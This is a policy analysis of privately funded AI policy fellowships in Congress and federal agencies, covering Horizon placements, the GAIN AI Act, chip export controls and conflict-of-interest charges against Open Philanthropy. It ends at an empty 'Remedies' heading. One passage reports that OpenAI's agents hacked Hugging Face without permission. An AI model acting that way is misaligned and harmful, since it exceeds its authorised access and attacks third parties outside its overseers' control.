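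The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also outlived the order. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), published six months after the revocation, describes it as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny that is likely to rise over time. The European Union had set a stricter threshold of 10²⁵. The survival of the American threshold shows little about RAND's part in the order, because the figure was in print before Alstott testified.

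Third Way (2026), a centre-left think tank, responded to the June order by complaining that presidents had built up and torn down the rules for advanced AI several times since 2023. It argued that executive orders are the wrong way to regulate AI, because developers can't plan around rules that change with each administration.

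## What fellows have done in Congress and the agencies

Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan held senior White House posts, and Jeff Alstott advised the White House from RAND. A congressional fellow has much less authority. A fellow's writing may never be released, and when it is, it almost always carries a member's name.

### The daily work

In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, the roboticist Anna Nickelson describes a year with Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat. She spent most of her time on work for the Senate Commerce Committee, which held a hearing or a markup (a meeting to amend and vote on bills) almost every week. For each one Luján planned to attend, she and her colleagues spent two to five days on a briefing memo. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, and checked the senator's record on the subject. They then wrote questions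 that he could ask and a witness could answer within five minutes. On the subcommittee where Luján was the senior Democrat, they also helped choose and prepare the minority's witness.

Nickelson also drafted bills with offices of both parties, wrote oversight letters and attended closed meetings with chief executives. Her training helped most with lobbyists. Where a generalist might have taken a company's word, she could ask technical questions that showed the company wasn't really trying to solve a problem.

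Fellows' work depends on the office and how much freedom its senior staff allow. POGO found that fellows are often indistinguishable from permanent staff and may represent the member in meetings. In Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes*, Charlie Mlcek, a Horizon fellow at the House Energy and Commerce Committee, describes pitching members ideas for bills, letters and hearings. An engineer who also worked for Luján told IEEE-USA InSight that new staff inherit bills at every stage, from rough ideas to texts awaiting a vote.

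Other people must approve each product before it has any effect.

| What a fellow may draft | Who must approve it | What it does then |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing memo | Usually a senior aide | Informs the member |
| Hearing question | The member, who chooses whether to ask it | Puts an answer on the record |
| Letter to a company or agency | Every member who signs it | Requests information or action |
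| Bill | The member, then normally a committee, both chambers and the president | Becomes law only after the last step |
| Amendment to a larger bill | The sponsor, the chamber, then negotiators from both chambers | Becomes law if the final bill keeps it and passes |
| Agency memo or draft rule | Supervisors, agency lawyers and the agency's leaders | Binds companies only once the agency issues the rule |

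These approvals make it unlikely that a fellow could advance a policy against the office's wishes, but they are a weaker check on which options the office considers. A senator who reads a three-page memo before a hearing may never learn which options its writers left out.

### The 2023 placements

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* identified Horizon fellows in six congressional offices important to AI legislation. Three were the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI bills with then-Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Politico asked the offices what their fellows did.

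| Office | Fellow's subject | What the office said |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich (Democrat) | AI | The fellow always works under senior aides and legislative staff, and the senator decides policy |
| Rounds (Republican) | AI | No reply |
| Young (Republican) | Biosecurity | The fellow has "limited involvement in AI policymaking" and mostly supports Young's work on a biotechnology commission |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | AI | Would not say whether the fellow was working on his licensing plans |
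| House Science Committee | AI | The fellow works under policy staff on the committee's priorities, including innovation and competitiveness |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI | The fellow worked largely on policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time |

Politico concluded that fellows appeared to be "taking direct roles in writing AI bills". The offices confirmed less, and only the Commerce Committee connected its fellow to a named law. Photographs show the Rounds and Heinrich fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September, but not what they contributed. Open Philanthropy's website said fellows would help with "drafting legislation", but this was a general job description.

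The offices had reason to be guarded, since a reporter was asking whether a billionaire's money had influenced them. Representative John Garamendi's office was more forthcoming when it spoke to APS News (2026), a physics society's publication, about a physicist on its staff. A colleague there said that the fellow, Ryan Nesselrodt, had built support for a shipbuilding bill, organised briefings and "informed negotiations". Similar detail about an AI bill would establish that a fellow had participated in it, although a friendly interview encourages colleagues to give generous credit.

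### The Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework

Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published their framework, an outline for a law with no bill text, in September 2023. Much of it had little to do with catastrophic risks. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risks, testing models before release and reporting incidents, and the body could audit it. The senators also wanted a right to sue for harm caused by AI, protections for children and limits on exports to rival countries.

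Blumenthal's fellow had worked at OpenAI immediately before coming to Congress. The senator's spokesperson told Politico that Blumenthal "makes his own, independent decisions on policy", but wouldn't discuss the fellow's part in the licensing plans. It is unclear from that response whether the fellow contributed to them.

Sam Altman of OpenAI had proposed licensing to the senators in person that May, at a hearing Blumenthal chaired, so they didn't need a fellow to hear about it. Alstott says his own plan had also already reached congressional staff. Dated drafts of the outline and the fellow's start date would show whether the fellow could have introduced the idea or only worked out its details.

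### Export controls in a committee and an agency

Horizon's own profiles give more detail on two later fellows. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls", according to the Washington Examiner. The other, a data scientist at BIS, researched export controls and whether they could reduce "converged AI and bio risks". Both received offers to stay in government.

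Of these cases, the BIS project is the clearest sign of a concern with catastrophe, since the bureau had justified its 2022 chip rule on military and human rights grounds. The fellow also worked on a subject important to the original funder, inside the agency that writes the rules. But research may never affect a rule, and "supporting" controls could mean anything from drafting a bill to arranging a briefing. Horizon also uses such profiles to promote the fellowship.

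For most other agency placements, the public record gives only the agency's name. Binghamton University lists the State Department and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among past hosts but doesn't describe the work. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy some examples of fellows' subjects across agencies, Congress and think tanks, none of them obviously suited to a campaign about runaway AI: auditing AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa, and Russian biotechnology.

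### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose office had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. He and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, then proposed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would require licences to export advanced AI chips to all but a list of exempt countries. Companies would have to offer the chips to American buyers before selling them to China or another country under an American arms embargo.

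If Nvidia agreed to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company, it would have to publish the price and quantity and wait at least 15 business days. An American startup that asked for 3,000 of the chips at that price would take priority. Nvidia would also have to certify that no American customer was already waiting for the same or a comparable chip, that the sale wouldn't create such a backlog, and that the Chinese buyer wasn't getting better terms. Without the certificate, BIS would have to refuse the licence.

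The backlog condition was the strictest part. According to the amendment's opening statement, Americans were waiting months for chips, and while that was true, no seller could honestly certify that nobody was waiting. During a shortage, giving American customers priority in this way would therefore have worked much like banning sales to China.

Banks used the defence bill because it usually passes. Most successful federal AI legislation since ChatGPT's release has passed as part of it, according to Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The Senate kept the measure and passed the defence bill by 77 votes to 20 in October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes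 Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

The House version had no such provision. Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Nvidia argued that the law was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. In December, negotiators left the measure out of the final bill. Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* attributes Nvidia's victory to a fierce lobbying campaign, with the White House on the company's side.

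Part of the idea may have survived in the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule that moved Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review. The rule required exporters to certify that American supply was sufficient and that production for China wouldn't take factory capacity from American customers. Senator Banks says it incorporated the "core principles" of his bill. The conditions do resemble the bill, but the rule made sales to China easier, and Banks has an incentive to claim that his failed bill influenced policy.

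Banks then wrote a successor, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and got it into the Senate's next defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It would extend the ban on selling the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports wouldn't reduce American supply. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales, which committee members wanted in the final defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

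Only timing connects the Horizon fellow to the GAIN AI Act. While the fellow was in Banks's office, that office and Warren's wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. The Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the later bill and got no reply. The letters show that Banks's office was interested in the subject before the bill, but the fellow might have prompted that interest, or Banks might have wanted a fellow because of it. Banks says his motive is military competition with China, which can be explained without the influence of a safety-minded fellow.

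### Fellows who oppose regulation, and the grades so far

The fellows' essays that the Washington Examiner mentions also oppose burdensome AI regulation. But the Examiner doesn't name the writers, and the essays don't show that anyone argued against a safety rule while working in a government office. Mlcek, who volunteered for Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, told Washington and Lee University that he was focused on "promoting American AI innovation and ensuring national security". Earlier in the year he joined his committee, its Republican majority had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. So a fellowship that safety-minded donors helped start can supply staff to lawmakers who want less regulation.

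On the four-grade scale for influence, no Horizon case gets beyond participation.

| Case | Highest grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and Rounds | Presence | Politico's reporting and photographs of the AI forum |
| Young | Participation, mainly in biotechnology | The office's statement |
| House Science Committee | Participation in AI work, with no named bill | The committee's statement |
| Senate Commerce Committee | Participation in policy related to the CHIPS and Science Act | An aide's statement |
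| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Presence | The office declined to describe the fellow's part |
| House Foreign Affairs Committee | Participation in export control work | Horizon's profile |
| BIS | Participation in research | Horizon's profile |
| GAIN AI Act | Presence in the office before the bill | The Examiner's reporting |

Other fellowships sometimes document their fellows' work better. Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics Policy* describes a student, Allison Jia, who spent a summer with the Senate homeland security committee helping to finalise the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill on how the government buys and uses AI. The bill came partly from a hearing that an earlier Stanford fellow had helped organise. This is good evidence that two fellows took part in the work that led to the bill, though it comes from the university that runs the programme.

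### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody appears to have published a study of how congressional AI fellows change policy. Founders Pledge looked mainly at placements and careers. Zwetsloot expects many of the benefits to be "nebulous and long-term", as more officials become able to get informed answers about technology. He may be right, but such benefits would be hard to detect even if they were large.

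A simple comparison of offices with and without fellows would mislead, because offices choose whether to have them. For example, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in June 2026 to make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. In July he co-sponsored another requiring them to be able to shut down their models. In October he was recruiting an AI fellow, according to *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026). If he introduces more safety bills in 2027, such a comparison would credit the new fellow, even though Moran was interested in AI safety before the fellow arrived.

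Bills also have many unnamed contributors, including the lawyers in each chamber who turn proposals into legal language. *How My Congressional Fellowship Informed My Research Agenda* (2025) describes a former fellow's work on the Magnitsky Act, which imposed sanctions on Russian officials. An earlier version of the bill existed, and the new one still had to be approved by a committee whose chair belonged to the other party. The fellow could have done valuable work without being the reason the bill passed. Another legislative fellow wrote in Stanford REAP's *Technology, National Security, and Public Policy* that legislation rarely survives as first drafted. Searching the final law for a fellow's wording could therefore miss that fellow's influence.

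Finally, someone else might have done the same work without Horizon. Rounds had a Horizon fellow in 2023 and has a technologist from another programme in 2026, according to TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*. He might have found a different AI fellow sooner if Horizon had not existed.

### A study that could measure it

A better study would compare each office that a fellow joined with the offices that fellow turned down. Most Horizon fellows receive several offers, so such offices should exist. Researchers would count each office's AI bills, letters and hearing questions for a year before and a year after the placement. People who didn't know which offices had fellows would classify each item by its aim, such as preventing catastrophe, reducing present harms or competing with China.

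Suppose offices that hosted a fellow went from asking an average of four questions a year about catastrophic risk to asking ten, while offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one went from four to eight. Four of the hosts' six additional questions would reflect a general rise in interest, so the estimated effect of a fellow would be two questions a year.

Fellows might still pick the offices most likely to act on AI, which would inflate the estimate. To prevent this, Horizon could ask each fellow to name two offices they would be equally happy to join, then pick one at random. Comparing host offices with offices that have no fellow would show the effect of an extra technical person. To come closer to testing the critics' claim that Horizon's fellows push a particular outlook, the study should also compare Horizon's hosts with offices that have TechCongress fellows.

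The main obstacle is the small number of offices. Suppose 20 percent of offices would introduce an AI safety bill in a given year without a fellow, and a fellow raises this to 30 percent. The study would need about 290 offices in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting this effect at a 5 percent significance level. If a fellow raised the rate to 50 percent, about 36 offices in each group would be enough. The Examiner counted only 15 Horizon placements in congressional offices, and TechCongress (2026) started 16 fellows that January. The researchers would have to combine several years of placements, and even then could detect only large effects on bills. Hearing questions and letters are more common, so they would be better measures.

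Senate offices' reports on outside pay could identify many host offices, but the fellowship organisations would have to share their records of offers. The study might also underestimate influence that spreads between offices. If a fellow in Banks's office changed a letter that Warren also signed, Warren's office would show the effect despite having no fellow. Agencies have too few comparable offices for this method, so dated drafts and interviews with colleagues would be more useful there.

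### Congress's own AI staff

No House member appears to have a personal staffer who works only on AI, according to Irwin. Moran's new fellow, who will join his personal staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027, looks set to be the first, and Irwin reports that others are likely to follow. In most offices, an aide covers AI along with other subjects. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation says that aides come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". His organisation, like Horizon, offers to fill that gap, in its case through a fellowship that trains conservative staff.

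Committee staff supply most of the technical knowledge that reaches members, and the majority party hires most of those staff. According to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), Democrats will take over the majority in January. They will then choose many of the people who brief members on AI. Moran is not on any of the committees that handle the main AI bills, which gives him a practical reason to want his own expert.

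One person per office would still leave Congress without a shared source of advice. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment. Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, thinks an equivalent would now cost about $100 million a year, roughly twice the old office's budget after adjusting for inflation. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships, but asks why Congress relies on the private sector for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". He told Transformer that few politicians will argue for the money because voters often think Congress has too many staff.

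## Whether the funding creates a conflict of interest

Public criticism of outside-paid AI staff grew sharply after Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023. The article argued that Open Philanthropy was paying people to work on AI rules while it had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies those rules would govern. Senators and other journalists repeated the charge over the next three years, and some introduced errors.

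### What Politico established

Politico used documents, interviews and Horizon's website to show that more than a dozen fellows held posts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It also described Open Philanthropy's grants to the think tanks and the foundation's links to the two companies. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, did not deny the links but disputed what they meant.

The Politico article's larger claims were inferences that the network could crowd out other worries about AI and might benefit the companies tied to it. The article did not identify a clause that a fellow had written to help a company, or an instruction from the funder to a fellow. Its strongest support came from critics' judgements. Tim Stretton of POGO said that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has specific policy interests. He also said that the AI industry was putting its own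 people into Congress, and called that "a conflict of interest".

Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) dropped the earlier hedges and wrote in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Yet Politico had found much of its evidence on Horizon's public website.

### Senator Cruz's letters and the later reports

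On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation. The White House had announced that agencies had finished every task due within 180 days of the 2023 executive order, after hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. In his letter to Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, he asked for the name and duties of everyone working there on an IPA assignment or a similar arrangement, and for a copy of each written agreement, which would show who paid for the assignment.

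Cruz drew a conclusion without waiting for them. Citing a New York Post article, he wrote that Dustin Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council (NSC), the Defense Department and Commerce. Of the three, only Commerce received one of his letters. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*, went further, referring to staff funded by "Big Tech companies", though the donors it named were two individuals, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt.

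The agencies had until 15 July to answer. Cruz then wrote to RAND on 13 September about its part in the executive order and gave it until 27 September to respond. When the Washington Examiner covered the subject again in April 2026, Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment.

The Examiner's own reporting was more careful in some respects. In a 2026 article, the Examiner established how Georgetown paid Ben Buchanan and conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. But it introduced him as one of the staff who "ultimately pushed for policies supported by Anthropic", based on a 2025 letter in which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip export controls. Anthropic sent the letter more than two years after the first controls, so it is poor evidence of why officials adopted them. Buchanan said in his defence that "Congress passed the Intergovernmental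 Personnel Act to bring technical academics into government".

Several errors have passed from one account to the next.

| Claim | Who made it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz pays the salaries of AI staff at the NSC, Defense and Commerce | Cruz, July 2024 | Horizon pays its own fellows, partly with money from his foundation. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's pay |
| Big Tech companies pay the salaries | Cruz's press release | The IPA does not let companies lend staff, and the named donors were individuals |
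| Open Philanthropy is the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic | Cruz, September 2024 | Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of its money |
| Jason Matheny is a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Cruz, September 2024 | He had left in December 2023 |
| The IPA covers fellows on Capitol Hill | Politico, Fortune and the Examiner | It does not appear to cover the offices of members or committees |
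| The Trump administration rescinded the chip export rule | The Examiner, 2026 | It withdrew the worldwide framework of January 2025. The 2022 controls on China stayed in force |

Correcting the error about Matheny helps RAND less than it might seem to. In September 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named him among the first five trustees of the Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's page *Making AI systems you can rely on* later stated that he had stepped down that December "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Anthropic has since removed that passage, but the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* preserves it. By June 2025, the page listed three trustees, not including Matheny.

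Cruz's claim was therefore nine months out of date. His argument would have been stronger in the past tense, because Matheny was a trustee on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed the executive order that RAND had helped with.

Cruz also missed Paul Christiano's tie to Anthropic. In his letter to Commerce, Cruz complained that Christiano, the head of AI safety at the government's new AI Safety Institute, had once worked at OpenAI. But Christiano had been an Anthropic trustee much more recently, until April 2024, when he stepped down to take the government job.

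### The ties between the funder and the companies

The links differ in kind. Some involved shares, while others gave a person a say in a company's decisions without any prospect of profit.

| Tie | Dates | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company | 2016 | Investors' money going to Moskovitz's company |
| Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million | 2017 | A grant for safety work, with no shares in return |
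| Holden Karnofsky, a leader of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board | 2017–2021 | A vote on the board |
| Moskovitz and Tuna held shares in Anthropic | 2021 to early 2025 | A financial stake, from a funding round of $124 million in all |
| Moskovitz was an observer on Anthropic's board | Not public | A seat without a vote |
| Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board | Until 2024 | One of four votes in 2023, and no financial interest, according to Levine |
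| Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Trust | September to December 2023 | A say in choosing directors, with no financial interest |

Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, its chief executive. He joined the company in January 2025, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He has said he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. If he had been a federal official, the conflict-of-interest law would have treated her shares much like his own, but it does not apply to foundation staff.

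Most of these links have ended. According to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, Muehlhauser left the board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. But Anthropic still recruits trustees who work in policy. In June 2026 it listed Richard Fontaine as a trustee. He was leading the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) when he joined the Trust. CNAS has received Open Philanthropy grants and publishes arguments against selling scarce AI chips to China, a position close to Anthropic's. Anyone who thought Matheny's seat was a problem has at least as much reason to ask about Fontaine's.

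### Whether the donors gain financially

The financial charge is the most serious of the four that critics make, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic from 2021 until early 2025.
2. In those years Open Philanthropy paid for fellows and think tanks that worked on AI policy.
3. Some of the policies they worked on would have made Anthropic more valuable.
4. Moskovitz therefore stood to profit from the work of people his money supported.

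The first two premises are true. The third is plausible for the chip controls, which hold back Chinese competitors, though nobody has measured what the controls are worth to Anthropic. That premise is much less certain for licensing, which one of Anthropic's founders publicly opposed.

Levine told Politico that it was "misguided" to think the foundation, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". Moskovitz said that he had invested to promote safety and that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Both men spoke about motive, but a conflict of interest depends on circumstances. Even an honest judge, for example, should not hear a case involving a company in which the judge owns shares.

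The sums give each side some support. Moskovitz's stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million by 2025, so a policy that raised its value by 1 percent would have been worth $5 million, more than the first Horizon cohort cost. But his fortune was nearly $19 billion in 2023, and the couple have given away billions through Open Philanthropy, so a gain of a few million dollars is a poor explanation for giving on that scale.

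In early 2025 the couple moved the shares to a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling them. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times article on the transfer, published on the day Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. By then the stake was worth billions. The Examiner wrote that it had gone to Moskovitz's "charity", but Levine declined to tell the Times which nonprofit holds it.

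The transfer rebuts the charge of personal gain from 2025 onwards. The Examiner repeated Stretton's 2023 quotation in an article later in 2025 without mentioning that the donor had given up the shares. The nonprofit, however, will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers, and if it funds AI policy work, its grantees will also have an interest in Anthropic's success.

Other donors' shares raise the same problem on a larger scale. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Some of this money will pay for scrutiny of the companies it came from. For example, Redwood Research, which investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving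 (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). AI policy groups' budgets are probably more closely tied to AI companies' share prices now than when Politico first wrote about the link.

None of this shows that a fellow had a personal financial stake. The closest case is the fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office who came directly from OpenAI. A former employee who kept shares in the company would have a far more direct financial interest than a fellow connected to it only through a donor, but Politico did not report whether this fellow had any shares.

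### Whether the source of the money is hidden

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and the AI companies. Officials may not know who funds a fellow from an unfamiliar institute. If they don't, they can't allow for the funder's outlook and will trust the fellow's advice more than they otherwise would. Skaggs asked Politico to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC supplying congressional offices with foreign policy experts through a foundation that seemed independent. "There should be full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," he said.

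Much about the fellowship was public. Open Philanthropy advertised it under its own name for two years and published the first grant. Horizon lists its fellows and their previous employers online, which is how Politico learned about a fellow's previous job at OpenAI.

The funding is harder to trace than the people involved. Levine would not tell Politico how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant, saying the figure was "in flux". Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, did not answer when asked what share of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Most of Horizon's later income came through donor-advised funds, so the original donors are unknown. Skaggs was mostly wrong if he meant the fellows' link to Open Philanthropy was secret, but the case for the full disclosure he demanded is stronger now than in 2023. Horizon could meet that demand by naming every donor above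 a modest amount.

### Whether present harms lose attention

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued that Open Philanthropy's network draws Congress's limited attention to catastrophes that may never happen, so lawmakers will neglect people whom AI is hurting now through bias, misinformation and lost privacy. This objection would apply even if no donor owned shares in AI companies. Raji called the network's concerns "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing".

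There is good evidence that the network drew attention to catastrophic risks from AI. In late 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety. In May 2023, the center organised a public letter warning of a "risk of extinction from AI". After RAND's Jeff Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

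It is less clear that other subjects suffered. Levine said the foundation also funds many AI policy groups that don't particularly share its fear of catastrophe. Blumenthal's licensing framework and Biden's executive order also dealt with present harms. In September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing on AI and civil rights at the Capitol, which Senator Cory Booker attended. These examples suggest concern about one kind of harm can bring attention to others, though Raji could reply that civil rights would have had a larger place without the competition. She thought her side was badly outmatched in money and organisation.

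The word "speculative" is also less accurate than it was. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Irwin, Representative Nathaniel Moran's incident reporting bill, introduced about a month before, was still the only one that would have forced the company to disclose the attack. Human extinction is still a forecast, but AI systems that attack outside targets without permission are a present harm. Staff who had prepared for such events would have been useful to Congress that summer, whatever their funders believed about extinction.

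### Whether licensing would entrench large companies

A company that needs a government licence to develop advanced AI must pay for lawyers, tests and security before it earns anything. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford this, but smaller rivals often can't. Raji concluded that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help the largest companies by promoting licensing, which "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Cruz made a similar claim about the reporting duties in Biden's order.

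Levine argued the opposite. He said that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", and that start-ups building less dangerous systems would gain an advantage because they would be exempt.

A hypothetical licence shows why they disagree. Suppose it costs $10 million a year and applies only to models above a high threshold of computing power. A company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on the licence. A start-up that makes small medical models spends nothing, as Levine said. But a company that has raised $100 million to compete with the leaders must spend a tenth of that on one year's licence. Levine is therefore right about firms that stay below the threshold, but Raji's point holds for those that want to cross it. A fixed threshold also catches more companies as computing gets cheaper, so Levine's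 answer would weaken over time unless officials kept raising the threshold.

The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition weighs against the idea that Open Philanthropy's grantees promoted licensing to help Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

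The charge has continued beyond the licensing debate. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei rejected the accusation. Congress has not created a licensing system, so no company has yet gained from one. Raji's warning about design is still useful to anyone drafting a licensing law, and it would apply equally if the idea had come from a donor with no connection to AI.

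### Money or conviction

A person with a financial conflict could make money from a decision, while a person with an ideological commitment wants the decision for its own sake, even if it left them worse off. The chip controls can't show which motive explains Open Philanthropy's network, because someone worried about catastrophe and someone who owned Anthropic shares could both favour them. Cases where the two motives would lead to different positions are more informative.

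The order of events suggests that the funding was motivated by conviction rather than financial interest. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and CSET in January 2019, and Saif Khan published his first proposals for chip controls later that year. Anthropic was not founded until 2021. In 2023 Matheny publicly recommended licensing, which Clark had opposed, and joined Anthropic's Trust at about the same time. On the day of the company's stock market listing, Moskovitz told the Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". He had less to lose by saying this than he would have before 2025, but it was still an unlikely statement from someone trying to protect an investment.

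Many people in AI safety have turned against Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) describes more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters, including a former Anthropic researcher, who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". People who mainly wanted to raise Anthropic's value would not behave like this, though most of the people Nolan quotes were not placed in government by Open Philanthropy.

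Financial interest could still lead a think tank that hopes for money from Anthropic's employees to drop a report critical of Anthropic before anyone outside hears of it. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often and how harshly Coefficient Giving's grantees criticised Anthropic and OpenAI for similar failures.

On present evidence, conviction explains the network's behaviour much better than profit does. This does not answer every criticism. Raji objected that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology", and a donor selling his shares would not change that. A sincere donor can also be more persistent than a greedy one, because he will keep paying for a policy that loses him money. The concern is that a few rich people can place more staff in Washington to represent their view of AI than its public support would justify. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns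 the power of philanthropy, and calling it a conflict of interest makes it harder to find the right remedy.

### Other outside-paid staff by the same standard

Levine and Zwetsloot both answered critics by pointing out that TechCongress and AAAS also pay for congressional fellows. The comparison helps them against Stretton's strictest rule, which would bar fellows from working on any subject in which their funder has specific policy interests. Under that rule, a physics society couldn't sponsor a fellow who works on research budgets, and an environmental foundation couldn't sponsor one who works on clean energy. Fellows would mostly work on subjects their sponsors knew and cared little about.

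Horizon would have exceeded TechCongress's limit of 25 percent per funder in its first year, when all its income came from funders tied to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz, like Schmidt, also had a stake in a company that AI policy would affect. Venkatasubramanian made this comparison when he accused Open Philanthropy of following "the same playbook". Their financial interests differed in degree, however. Schmidt had stakes in several AI companies, while Moskovitz had one known investment in a leading AI developer, promised the proceeds to charity and later gave it up.

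Staff whom companies pay directly have a clearer conflict of interest. A drug company that lends a scientist to a House committee can promote her when she returns, and it profits if a law favors it. A Horizon fellow has no such employer to return to, and the donor is at least one step further removed from the fellow. Financial objections to Horizon therefore apply more strongly to corporate fellows.

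Companies can also influence policy through lobbying. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, about 24 times the cost of the first Horizon cohort. Fellows work more closely with policymakers than lobbyists do, because they join the staff that lobbyists have to persuade. But offices with nobody who understands AI will depend more on lobbyists' account of it.

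AI companies have begun to run fellowships. In June 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Corps, which places people early in their careers in nonprofits (Fortune, 2026). It does not place them in government. But if one of these nonprofits campaigned on AI regulation that affected Anthropic, Anthropic would be paying one of the nonprofit's workers. That would be a closer financial tie than any critics have found between Anthropic and a Horizon fellow.

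### Remedies

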